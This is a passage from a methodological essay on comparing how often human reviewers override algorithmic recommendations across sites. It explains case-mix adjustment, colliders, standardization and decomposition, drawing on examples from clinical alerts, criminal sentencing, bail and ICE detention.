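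Faculty overrode alerts less often than residents, and adjustment hardly changed the gap. This is fairly good evidence of a real difference between reviewers, since the doctors worked in the same department and used the same software. It isn't conclusive, because patients weren't randomly assigned to doctors. Faculty received only 1,691 of the alerts, and they may have stepped in for patients who were unusual in ways that a severity score and a main complaint don't capture.

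### Does earlier use of a drug explain the gap between specialties?

A more recent study, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025), found much larger differences between specialties. It examined alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system, between May 2020 and December 2024. The alerts concern patients with a gene variant that makes them break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly, which raises the risk of side effects. Doctors overrode an alert by ordering the painkiller anyway, without changing the dose.

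Doctors overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 4% in emergency care (3 of 75 alerts), 14% for hospital inpatients, 31% in orthopaedics, 52% in family and internal medicine (523 of 1,008) and 57% in rheumatology (64 of 112).

One possible explanation is that the specialties prescribe to patients at different stages of treatment. A family doctor often renews a painkiller that the patient already takes without trouble, while an emergency doctor is more likely to start one. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients with an earlier prescription for these drugs and 4% for patients without one.

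Differences of that size could in principle produce the whole gap. If every specialty overrode at those two rates, a 4% override rate in emergency care would mean that almost none of its patients had taken the drugs before, and a 52% rate in family and internal medicine would mean that about 86% had.

In the regression, however, earlier use as recorded in this model explains little of the gap between primary care and other specialties, although it has a very large effect on overrides. From the study's counts, the crude odds ratio for family and internal medicine against all other specialties is 2.99. After Massmann and colleagues adjusted for earlier use, the patient's genetic type and whether the order came from a preset group of orders, it was 2.72, with an interval from 2.00 to 3.68.

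The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the adjusted one comes from a model that also accounts for differences between individual patients, and such models tend to give ratios further from 1. The true reduction may therefore be larger than it looks. The model also compares primary care with all other specialties combined, not with emergency care alone.

The model also records earlier use only as yes or no, although doctors overrode about 75% of alerts when the last prescription was less than 409 days old and 29% when it was older. Massmann and colleagues found the 409-day cutoff in the same data, so the contrast might be weaker elsewhere. But if family doctors mostly renew recent prescriptions, some of the remaining gap still comes from their patients. The rest could come from habit, knowing the patient well, or a different view of the risk.

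A specialty describes both the doctor and the patients the doctor sees. To separate the effects of the two, a researcher would need to observe emergency doctors renewing long-standing prescriptions and family doctors treating emergencies, but few such cases exist. Auditors face the same difficulty when one office handles all appeals and another handles all first applications.

### When the kind of recommendation matters

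Override rates can vary widely between kinds of case without varying widely between sites. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95% of them overall, including 98% of dose-range alerts but only 12% of stop-order alerts.

Despite this contrast, stop-order alerts barely affect the overall override rate, because there were only 1,116 of them. Removing them all would raise the rate by about 0.02 percentage points. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of the alerts, and doctors overrode 95% of these warnings. A kind of case can distort a comparison between sites only if it is common at one or more of them, as sex offences are in the first invented district.

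At the two Riyadh hospitals combined, override rates also differed between outpatients (97.8%) and inpatients (93.6%). Three types of alert made up 98% of the total, and their override rates ranged from 94.7% for duplicates to 97.8% for dose range. A different mix of these three could therefore explain up to about three of the four percentage points between the settings. The doctors' stated reasons would not have helped an auditor check this, because the log contains no reason for 38% of the overrides, and 68% of the free-text reasons were meaningless characters, such as a single letter.

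Anthropic reports that, with a current AI model, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The rejection rate is thirteen times as high for plans, even though the person, the software and often the project are the same.

If two customers' users reject at these rates, a customer whose log contains 950 permission requests and 50 plans will show an override rate of 4.8%, while one with 700 requests and 300 plans will show 13.8%. Anthropic gives no breakdown by customer, so it is unknown how much the mix varies between real customers.

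Anthropic interprets the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that users examine them more closely than permission requests. Its experiment with planted dangerous commands also suggests that users don't check permission requests carefully. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, and someone who rejects a plan may only want a different approach. We therefore can't tell from the two rejection rates how much of the difference comes from closer scrutiny and how much from a higher share of proposals that deserve rejection.

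Users also decide which requests they see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Like automatic clearance, such rules probably raise the rejection rate for the remaining prompts. Because reviewers partly determine their own case mix here, an auditor who controlled for it as an outside factor would remove some of the behaviour the audit is meant to measure.

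### Lenient recommendations and the judges who reject them

Criminal courts provide evidence on whether override rates depend on the direction of a recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where a points-based score identifies low-risk people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. If the score is low enough, the cover sheet recommends diversion, the state's term for an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people with this recommendation. Over the same period, they followed the state's sentencing guidelines in about 80% of cases.

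The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that judges reject lenient recommendations far more often than others. The diversion recommendation widens the range of sentences that count as following the guidelines, so a judge who sends a low-risk defendant to jail for an ordinary term rejects the recommendation but still complies with the guidelines. Judges have to write a justification only when they depart from the guidelines, so rejecting diversion takes less effort than departing. When judges did depart from the guidelines, they were as likely to be more lenient as to be harsher.

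The defendant's age also affected whether judges followed the score. Young people tend to get high scores because age is a strong predictor of reoffending, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret these systematic departures as a sign that judges have aims other than the one the score was designed for. A court with many young defendants would therefore show more departures than one with few, even with the same judge.

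Virginia's judges also differed among themselves. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. These defendants are nearly alike, except that only one group gets the recommendation. Those who got it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. When they repeated the comparison judge by judge, Stevenson and Doleac found that some judges responded to the recommendation much more than others.

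Case mix is unlikely to explain a jump at the cut-off in a single judge's court, so this is better evidence of differences between reviewers than a comparison of crude rates. Still, some of the spread between judges will be chance, because each judge sees few defendants close to the cut-off, and those defendants may differ between courts. Most convictions in Virginia also come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before a judge approves it, so if a court's sentences don't follow the score, the reason may be the prosecutor's scepticism rather than the judge's.

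### Do Kentucky's counties differ for similar defendants?

Bail decisions in Kentucky seem well suited to testing whether sites differ on comparable cases, because judges across the state receive the same kind of risk assessment. A 2018 brief by the same two economists for the American Constitution Society reports that judges vary widely in how often they follow the recommendations. When the state made risk assessment mandatory, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 points.

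About a third of these defendants stayed in jail despite a score that favoured release. This share differs from the override rate because a judge can reject the recommendation by setting money bail, and a defendant who pays it still goes free.

How the software presents its result affects judges too. Kentucky's judges could see risk predictions before June 2011 but received explicit recommendations only afterwards. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to study the effect of the recommendations. For defendants near the border between moderate and high risk, a recommendation not to require money bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges risk less blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. If one site's software displays a score and another's adds a recommendation, reviewers may decide differently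 even on identical cases.

In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. This gap could mean that individual judges treated Black defendants more harshly, or that Black defendants more often came before judges who rejected lenient recommendations for everyone. Comparing Black and white defendants before the same judge would help distinguish these explanations.

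The same problem arises between counties. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, where people live in Kentucky determines whether they stay in jail, and nearly 60% of cases in the state involve money bail. But counties also differ in whom the police arrest and on what charges, so outcomes could vary even if all judges applied one standard. A fairer test would compare how often judges in each county reject the same recommendation for defendants with the same score. Even then, judges in one county might regularly see details of the charges or the defendant's circumstances that the score leaves out and that are rare in the next county.

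## Which differences between cases should an audit adjust for?

An auditor who compares Kentucky's counties could adjust for each defendant's score, age and charges. But adjusting for the number of hearings the judge had that day could hide a real difference between counties, and adjusting for the reasons the judge wrote down afterwards could make similar counties look different.

Which differences an audit should adjust for depends on its purpose. Suppose the retail chain's Leeds managers have ten minutes for each application and the Bristol managers have two. If head office wants to know whether Bristol reviews applications properly, the audit should not adjust for the lack of time, because that is part of what head office needs to know. If head office is deciding whether to discipline one Bristol manager, who doesn't set her own workload, it should compare her with managers who had as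 little time. A developer that wants to find the applicants its tool handles badly should not adjust for the type of applicant.

### A rule for comparing sites

An audit comparing sites should adjust only for logged items that were fixed before the reviewer acted and that the site did not cause. Bristol's two-minute limit exists before a manager opens a file, but the office set it, so the audit should not adjust for it.

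| Item in the log | Fixed before the reviewer acts? | Caused by the site? | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of post, applicant's experience | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool's recommendation and score | Yes | No | Yes, after checking what the score means at each site |
| Software version and date | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time per file, files per manager | Yes | Usually | No |
| Local instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
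| Notes and reasons written afterwards | No | Partly | No |

A small causal diagram illustrates the rule. It has "office" on the left, "override" on the right, and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The audit is meant to measure the office's total effect on overrides, through every path that follows the arrows from office to override.

"Type of post" goes above them in the diagram, with an arrow to each. It affects the office because applications for manager posts go to Leeds and seasonal ones to Bristol. It affects the override because managers disagree with the tool more often about experienced applicants. The type of post is a *confounder*, a common cause of both, so the auditor should adjust for it.

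One arrow runs from the office to "minutes per file" and another from there to the override, so minutes per file is a *mediator*, a step through which the office affects the result. Suppose managers in both cities override 12% of recommendations when they spend at least five minutes on a file and 4% when they spend less. Leeds managers spend at least five minutes on 90% of their files and Bristol managers on 10%, so Leeds overrides 11.2% and Bristol 4.8%. An auditor who adjusts for minutes will find no difference between the offices and will miss Bristol's time limit.

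"Written note" goes at the bottom, with arrows into it from both the office and the override, which makes it a *collider*, a common effect of two things. Offices have different rules about notes, and managers are more likely to explain an override than an approval. Suppose both offices review 1,000 cases and override 100, a rate of 10%. Leeds requires a note on every case, while Bristol's managers write one for each override and for 90 of their 900 approvals. If the auditor looks only at cases with notes, perhaps because they are easier to check, the override rate stays at 10% for Leeds but rises to 53% for Bristol.

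Workload is sometimes borderline. If head office sends Bristol twice as many files and refuses to hire anyone, the pressure comes from outside the site. The auditor can report the gap with and without an adjustment for workload. Head office needs the unadjusted figure because it shows what applicants in Bristol face.

### Does the same score mean the same thing at every site?

The tool's score passes both tests in the rule, because it exists before the reviewer acts, the site doesn't produce it, and reviewers respond to it. An audit can adjust for the score alone only if a given score is equally likely to be wrong at every site, even though the score seems to summarise how difficult a case is.

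Suppose the benefits agency's offices in Cardiff and Swansea use a tool that flags claims as false. In both cities, it flags 80% of false claims and 10% of genuine ones. But 5% of claims are false in Cardiff and 20% in Swansea. Reviewers at both offices clear 80% of wrongly flagged claims and 5% of correctly flagged ones.

| Per 1,000 claims | Cardiff | Swansea |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 40 | 160 |
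| Genuine claims flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | 33% |
| Flags that reviewers override | 78 of 135 (58%) | 72 of 240 (30%) |

An auditor who compared only flagged claims would find that Cardiff's reviewers override the software almost twice as often, although the software and the reviewers are equally good at both sites. A flag in Cardiff is more likely to be a mistake because false claims are rarer there.

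The tool itself can also work better at one site than at another. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examines a commercial model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from other patients varied between hospitals in the same network, so buying the same software for every site doesn't guarantee the same accuracy. Because the study concerns an older prediction model, it doesn't show how much current AI models vary.

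An auditor should therefore keep the score in the adjustment but check that cases with equal scores are comparable across sites. To do this, experts can decide a random sample of cases from each score range at each site without seeing the recommendation. If the tool is wrong in 30% of high-scoring cases at one site and 70% at another, equal scores do not make the cases comparable, and the auditor also needs to adjust for other features that account for the difference, such as the type of claim.

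### When sites record the same feature differently

Case features cause a similar problem when sites record them differently. Suppose Cardiff and Swansea now receive identical sets of 1,000 claims, 400 of them complex. Reviewers at both offices override 30% of recommendations on complex claims and 5% on simple ones. Cardiff's clerks mark every complex claim as complex, but Swansea's mark only half of theirs.

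| | Cardiff | Swansea |
|---|---|---|
| Claims marked complex | 400 | 200 |
| Overrides among claims marked complex | 120 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Overrides among all other claims | 30 of 600 (5%) | 90 of 800 (11.25%) |
| Crude override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Adjusted override rate | 12.5% | 16.9% |

The adjusted rates show what each office would override if 30% of its claims carried the mark, the share for the two offices combined. The crude rates are equal, as they should be, but the adjustment creates a gap of more than four percentage points because it treats Swansea's 200 unmarked complex claims as simple.

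Adjustment assumes that a recorded feature is associated with the same risk at every site. When that assumption fails, adjustment can increase the bias it was supposed to remove. Nicholl (2007) named this mistaken assumption the *constant risk fallacy* in *Case-mix adjustment in non-randomised observational evaluations*.

In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) found signs of the problem at four English hospitals whose adjusted death rates ranged from 88 to 140, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. Several factors used in the adjustment were more strongly related to death at some hospitals than at others. The researchers found that differences in how the hospitals coded and admitted patients were a credible explanation for two of these factors, a score for patients' other illnesses and a marker for emergency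 admission. A hospital that fails to record other illnesses seems to have healthier patients than it does, so its adjusted death rate looks too high.

An auditor can run the same check on override rates. In the example, reviewers override 5% of unmarked claims in Cardiff and 11.25% in Swansea, while the rates for marked claims are equal. An uneven pattern like this can be a sign of bad records, but it isn't proof, because Swansea's reviewers might be more willing to override recommendations on simple claims. To find out, the auditor can have one person classify a sample of claims from both offices without knowing which office each claim came from.

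Features from a central source, such as a date of birth or the legal basis of a claim, are usually safer to adjust for than features that depend on local judgment. Features that reviewers record themselves are the riskiest. If a manager ticks "unusual career" only after deciding to override the tool, the tick reflects that decision, even if the form lists it as a fact about the applicant.

### When adjustment hides unequal treatment

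Adjusting for some features gives a misleading answer about discrimination, even when those features are accurate and fixed in advance. Suppose Leeds managers override the hiring tool's interview recommendations for 30% of applicants with a career gap and 10% of other applicants. Half the women and a tenth of the men have a gap. The managers therefore turn down 20% of the recommended women and 12% of the recommended men.

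If the auditor adjusts for career gaps, the difference disappears, because managers treat women and men with the same career history alike. Whether this clears the managers depends on whether a gap predicts how well someone would do the job. If it does not, the managers are putting women at a disadvantage for no good reason, and the adjustment hides that disadvantage.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes *included-variable bias*, which arises when an analyst adjusts for a feature that differs between groups but has no legitimate bearing on the decision. Leaving out a feature can cause the opposite problem, *omitted-variable bias*, because the feature may be a good reason for the decision.

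Jung and colleagues use all the recorded features, but only to estimate the risk that the decision is supposed to depend on. The analyst then compares groups at equal estimated risk and tests how much errors in the estimate could change the result. A career gap would affect the comparison only to the extent that it predicts job performance. When they applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, they found that traditional tests could substantially underestimate disparities.

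In an audit of overrides, the relevant risk is usually the chance that the recommendation is wrong. To estimate it, the auditor needs cases where the right answer is known. The retail chain knows the right answer only for the applicants it hired, who may not resemble the other applicants. The method is easier to use where the organisation eventually sees the outcome whatever the reviewer decides.

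For a protected trait such as race, it is better to publish separate override rates for each group at each court than to publish only adjusted rates. Suppose judges at two courts all reject 20% of lenient recommendations for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. Half the defendants at the first court are Black, compared with a tenth at the second, so the overall override rates are 30% and 22%. Adjusting for race correctly removes this gap, since the judges at both courts behave alike. But an auditor who published only the adjusted rates would leave out the unequal treatment of Black and white defendants at both courts.

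### Reviewers who rarely meet an error

Case mix affects which decisions reviewers face, and it may also change how they work. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers who looked for a target in a series of images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

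Judging a recommendation differs from looking for an object in a picture, so the size of the effect may be quite different in an office. But reviewers at a site where the tool is nearly always right have a similar reason to stop looking. At York, the tool was wrong on 5% of the 2,000 monthly claims, and reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes. If the rarity of mistakes reduced the catch rate to 60%, York's override rate would fall only from 8.75% to 7.75%, but missed errors would double from 20 to 40 a month.

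Comparing York's complex claims with those at Hull, where the tool is wrong four times as often, would not remove this effect, because York's reviewers bring the habits they learned on easy claims to the complex ones. Whether an audit should remove it again depends on the purpose. York's reviewers might do just as well as Hull's if they had Hull's work, which matters if head office is judging the staff. For claimants, though, a mistake is still less likely to be noticed in York.

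Two sites are too few to estimate the effect of the overall error share anyway. Each site has only one such share, so the auditor can't separate its effect from the effects of other differences between York and Hull. The auditor would need many sites, or a site whose error share changed while its staff stayed the same.

### Which version of the tool did the reviewer see?

US immigration detention is a difficult real case for these rules. In 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports migrants, introduced a points-based tool to help officers decide whom to detain. The tool, described in *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021), uses database records and interview answers to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then recommends release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it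 makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to a supervisor. Whatever the tool recommends, a supervisor makes the final decision.

ICE's risk levels changed meaning over time, so comparing people with the same level across field offices could mislead an auditor. Koulish and Evans count 19 changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016, and the main ones fall into three periods.

| | July 2012 to December 2013 | January 2014 to January 2015 | From February 2015 |
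|---|---|---|---|
| Danger scores rated low | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Danger scores rated high | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| Flight scores rated low | −5 or less | −2 or less | 1 or less |
| Recommendation for medium flight risk and low danger | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Recommendation for low flight risk and high danger | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |

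The point values changed too. From February 2015, anyone who had entered the country without authorization after January 2014 received 14 points for it, enough to be rated a high flight risk regardless of family ties.

These changes can turn an approval into an override even when the officer does the same thing. If a supervisor set bond for someone with a low flight risk and a high danger rating, that decision counted as following the tool in 2014 but as overriding it in 2016. If one office handled most of its cases before February 2015 and another handled most of them afterwards, their override rates would differ for this reason alone. An auditor should compare cases from the same version of the tool and, ideally, from the same months.

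Whether an audit should adjust for the risk levels also depends on what it is testing. A comparison of overrides needs to account for them because officers saw them. But Koulish and Evans report that nobody outside the agency ever validated the flight-risk scores, so a test for discrimination that treated a "high" flight rating as a good reason to detain someone would risk the included-variable bias that Jung and colleagues warn about.

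### When the tool learns to agree with its reviewers

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) measured how often ICE officers dissented from the tool's risk ratings in two of these versions. In version 2.3, which ICE used around the 2012 election, officers dissented in 32.6% of cases with a low danger rating and 17.8% of cases with a high rating. In version 6.3, from 2015 and 2016, the rates were 20.3% and 1.7%.

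ICE judged the tool partly by how often its staff overrode it. In January 2014, headquarters told field offices that it was changing the scoring to match officers' existing decisions more closely, so that supervisors would need to override it less often. The fall in overrides therefore does not show that officers came to trust the tool. The new version gave criminal records more weight, and fewer people received a low rating. Koulish and Calvo (2021), in the published version of *The Human Factor*, conclude that larger gaps between dissent on low-risk cases and dissent on high-risk cases led to more punitive scoring later.

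This complicates the rule about what is fixed before the reviewer acts, because each recommendation came before the officer's decision but was partly shaped by earlier overrides. The problem is small when an auditor compares offices in the same month, because they all used the same national rules. It is serious in a comparison over time, because the officers would seem to be agreeing more with the tool when the tool had changed to match them.

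According to Koulish and Evans, overrides for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. In June, ICE stopped the tool from ever recommending release, and the override rate then dropped quickly. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a 2020 working paper, argues that the earlier dissent led to ICE's change.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change on 5 June. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Hausman reports that before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in over 90% of cases.

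If officers override detention recommendations less often than release recommendations, the overall override rate falls almost automatically when the tool recommends detention more often. Suppose officers override 60% of release recommendations and 1% of detention recommendations. If a tenth of recommendations are for release, the overall rate is 6.9%. If the tool then recommends detention for everyone, the overall rate falls to 1%, even though officers still override detention recommendations at the same rate.

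Hausman's figure of well over half is higher than the peak of almost 40% that Koulish and Evans report, probably because the two figures cover different cases. People with a low danger rating can still be a high flight risk, and for many of them the tool did not recommend release. An auditor who compares offices should separate cases by the tool's recommendation, because one risk level can cover several recommendations.

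### Should an audit adjust for caseload and politics?

Koulish and Calvo also asked how much of the gap between dissent on low-risk and high-risk cases came from measurable circumstances. They used a *decomposition*, a method that economists developed to study differences in pay. Let x be the average value of a circumstance and b the strength of its effect on dissent, with L for low-risk and H for high-risk cases. Then

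gap = (x_L − x_H) × b_H + (b_L − b_H) × x_L

The first term is the part of the gap that comes from differences in the two groups' circumstances. The second is the part that comes from officers responding differently to the same circumstances, which Koulish and Calvo call *punitive bias*. In version 2.3, circumstances accounted for 10.2 percentage points of the 14.9-point gap, leaving 4.7. In version 6.3, they accounted for 8.7 points of the 18.6-point gap, leaving 9.9.

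The calculation cannot prove that the second term measures only "punitive bias", because that term also includes the effects of any case characteristics missing from the data. The calculation also compares kinds of case, so an auditor who wants to compare offices would need to use the variables differently. The model has a separate term for each office, but Koulish and Calvo do not report those estimates.

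The circumstances Koulish and Calvo consider include the person's flight risk, the number and mix of cases at the office, and the number of days to the next presidential election. Under the rule for comparing sites, an audit should adjust for flight risk, but not for total caseload if the office could have assigned more staff. The mix of cases raises the same question as York's easy claims, because Koulish and Calvo suspect that an officer who has just read a violent offender's file will judge the next person more harshly.

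Elections are outside an office's control, and they seem to affect how often officers dissent. While version 6.3 was in use, officers' dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September. In the six weeks around that date, officers dissented from 26% of low danger ratings, but the rate was 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the next day. The people in custody are unlikely to have changed so much in two days, so most of the jump probably came from the officers.

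An auditor should compare offices over the same dates, so that an office with more cases in September doesn't look harsher just because of when its cases arrived. But if one office's officers reacted strongly to the endorsement and another's did not, the auditor should not adjust for that difference, because the audit is meant to measure how reviewers treat the people in front of them.

The data also show that circumstances are hard to adjust for separately when they change together. Offices were busiest just before the 2016 election, and their total caseload had a correlation of −0.85 with the number of days left, so it is difficult to estimate how much of a rise in dissent came from workload and how much from politics. Two measures of an office's case mix, the number of cases with a high flight risk and the number with a low danger rating, had a correlation of 0.998 in version 2.3, so estimates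 of their separate effects deserve little trust.

### Offices that skip the assessment

An override rate covers only cases in which the tool made a recommendation. In June 2024, the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, reported that officers had not run the tool for 33% of the people detained in the 2023 financial year (79,977 of 244,376). HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* gives the completion rates for several of the 25 field offices.

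| Field office | Share of required assessments completed |
|---|---|
| Newark | 100% |
| New York | 100% |
| Houston | 31.1% |
| Seattle | 29.4% |
| Denver | 24.7% |

Officers in San Antonio, where completion was higher, understood that everyone in custody needed an assessment, while officers in Houston said that each field office could "do things their way".

Over two years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended for detention, an override rate of about 3.5%. Suppose Denver had this rate among the quarter of its cases that it assessed. If it had assessed the remaining cases too, its overall rate would have been 0.9% if it overrode none of the extra recommendations and 76% if it overrode all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how little the completed assessments reveal about the unassessed cases.

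The gap would distort the override rate less if officers skipped assessments at random. The rate would be too high if Denver's officers ran the tool mainly when they were unsure what to do, because the assessed cases would be unusually difficult, and too low if they ran it mainly when they already intended to detain someone and wanted support for the decision. In the causal diagram, an assessment is like Bristol's written notes because both the office's practice and the officer's view of the case can affect whether it exists. Adjusting for age or criminal record within the assessed cases would not correct this bias, because the data don't include the officer's doubts.

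A completed assessment does not always produce a recommendation. In each of the three periods that Koulish and Evans studied, the tool left about 22% of cases to a supervisor. These cases should be excluded from the override rate because there was no recommendation to override. An auditor can still compare how often each office detains people in this group, which may reveal more about local attitudes than the overrides do.

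Another large group of cases, about 18%, involved people whom Congress requires ICE to detain. The tool recommended detention without bond for them whatever their risk level, and supervisors followed that recommendation 96.9% of the time. An office with many such cases will have a low override rate because the law leaves little room for its officers' judgment, so the auditor should analyse these cases separately.

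It is less clear whether an audit should adjust for *expedited removal*, a fast deportation procedure without a normal court hearing. It also leads to an automatic recommendation to detain, but ICE chooses which eligible people to put through it. If field offices differ in how readily they make that choice, a person's legal category depends partly on the office, and adjusting for it would hide a difference between offices that began before the supervisor opened the file.

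Officers' records of vulnerability have a similar weakness. The tool has a field for people whom detention could especially harm, such as pregnant women and victims of torture, and officers marked only 6% of people as vulnerable. Koulish and Evans argue that the true share must be higher because so many of the migrants were probably fleeing harm. An office that overlooks vulnerable people will seem to have an easier caseload, just as Swansea's office seemed to have simpler claims.

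The first table in an audit of these offices should therefore show how many cases each office received, how many it assessed and how many got a recommendation. An auditor could then restrict the comparison to the ten offices that completed at least 90% of their assessments. That would remove most of the selection problem but also leave out Houston, Seattle and Denver, where the Inspector General had the most reason to worry.

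## How do standardization, regression and matching make sites comparable?

After choosing the case features to adjust for, an auditor has to work out what each site's override rate would be if every site had the same mix of those features. In the invented example of Sites A and B, Site A overrides 5% of recommendations on routine cases and 30% on complex ones, while Site B overrides 6% and 35%. A's rate is lower on both types of case, but its crude rate is higher, at 25% compared with 11.8% for B, because 80% of A's cases are complex and 80% of B's are routine.

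### Direct standardization: the same mix for every site

*Direct standardization* keeps a site's own override rate for each kind of case and replaces its case mix with a standard one:

adjusted rate = sum over kinds of case of (share in the standard mix × site's override rate)

The 2,000 cases at the two sites are half routine and half complex, so an even mix is a natural standard.

Site A: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

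Site B: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 35% = 20.5%

B's rate is now three percentage points higher. Both figures are hypothetical rates that each site would have if half its cases were routine and half were complex, and its reviewers kept approving recommendations for each type as often as they do now.

The size of the gap depends on the standard.

| Standard mix | Site A | Site B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
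| A's own mix (80% complex) | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.2 points |
| Even mix | 17.5% | 20.5% | 3.0 points |
| B's own mix (20% complex) | 10.0% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |

An auditor should therefore choose a standard case mix that suits the purpose of the audit before looking at the results, and publish it with the results. If B's manager wants to know how A's reviewers would handle her cases, the right standard is B's own mix.

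Direct standardization requires a reliable override rate for every kind of case at every site. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, point out that a hospital with only five patients in a category may have a 0% death rate there by chance, and that direct standardization fails if a hospital has none. As an auditor adds features, many categories soon have few or no cases. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of case, more than the number of cases Site A reviewed.

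### Indirect standardization: the same reviewers for every site

*Indirect standardization* keeps a site's own cases but replaces its reviewers' override rates with reference rates, usually those of all sites combined. This gives the number of overrides expected if average reviewers had handled the site's cases. The auditor then divides the observed number by the expected number. In the example, reviewers at the two sites together overrode 58 of 1,000 routine recommendations (5.8%) and 310 of 1,000 complex ones (31%).

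| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overrides, routine cases | 200 × 5.8% = 11.6 | 800 × 5.8% = 46.4 |
| Expected overrides, complex cases | 800 × 31% = 248 | 200 × 31% = 62 |
| All expected overrides | 259.6 | 108.4 |
| Observed overrides | 250 | 118 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.96 | 1.09 |

A's reviewers overrode 4% fewer recommendations than expected for their cases, and B's overrode 9% more. Multiplying each site's ratio of actual to expected overrides by the overall override rate of 18.4% gives adjusted rates of 17.7% for A and 20.0% for B, close to the results from direct standardization.

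Small categories cause much less trouble in indirect standardization, because the reference rates come from all the sites. Pouw and colleagues say this is why hospital death rates are usually standardized indirectly. But an observed-to-expected ratio compares a site with the reference on that site's own cases, so two sites' ratios may not be comparable with each other.

Suppose head office applies the same reference rates to two more sites, C and D, where reviewers at both sites override 10% of recommendations on routine cases and 25% on complex ones. C has the same case mix as A, and D has the same case mix as B. C then has 220 overrides where the auditor expects 259.6, a ratio of 0.85. D has 130 where the auditor expects 108.4, a ratio of 1.20. Head office would conclude that D's reviewers override much more readily than C's, although the two groups would act alike on any given case.

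The ratios differ because reviewers at both sites override more than the reference on routine cases and less on complex ones. C's ratio mostly reflects its complex cases and D's its routine ones. Direct standardization to an even mix gives both sites 17.5%. In a starker example constructed by Pouw and colleagues, two hospitals have the same death rate for urgent patients and the same death rate for non-urgent patients, but their ratios are 136 and 61, where 100 means as many deaths as expected.

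According to StatsDirect's *Indirect Standardization and SMR*, a help page for statistical software, such ratios are comparable if each site's rates are a constant multiple of the reference rates. If D's reviewers overrode at 1.2 times the reference rate on both routine and complex cases, D's ratio would be 1.2 whatever its mix of cases.

The condition often fails in real data, though the damage can be small. Pouw and colleagues found that the effect of urgent admission on the risk of death differed between Dutch hospitals in 19 of 50 diagnosis groups. They then recalculated the ratios of 61 hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. The ratios changed by −2.6% to +5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups that did significantly better or worse than expected. The share of urgent patients at these hospitals ranged from 38% to 76%, a narrower spread than the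 20% and 80% in the example. An auditor whose sites differ more than that should use the ratios to judge each site against the reference, not to rank the sites.

### How much of the gap comes from the cases?

Head office may also want to know how much of the crude gap of 13.2 points between A and B comes from case mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a gap in 1955. It has two parts:

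part from mix = sum of (A's share − B's share) × average of the two sites' rates

part from behaviour = sum of (A's rate − B's rate) × average of the two sites' shares

| | Routine cases | Complex cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | −0.6 × 5.5% = −3.3 | 0.6 × 32.5% = +19.5 | +16.2 points |
| Reviewers' behaviour | −1% × 0.5 = −0.5 | −5% × 0.5 = −2.5 | −3.0 points |
| Gap between the crude rates | | | +13.2 points |

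Case mix alone would have put A's override rate 16.2 points above B's, but the reviewers' behaviour narrows that gap by three points. Expressing the effect of case mix as a percentage would be confusing, because it accounts for 123% of the observed gap.

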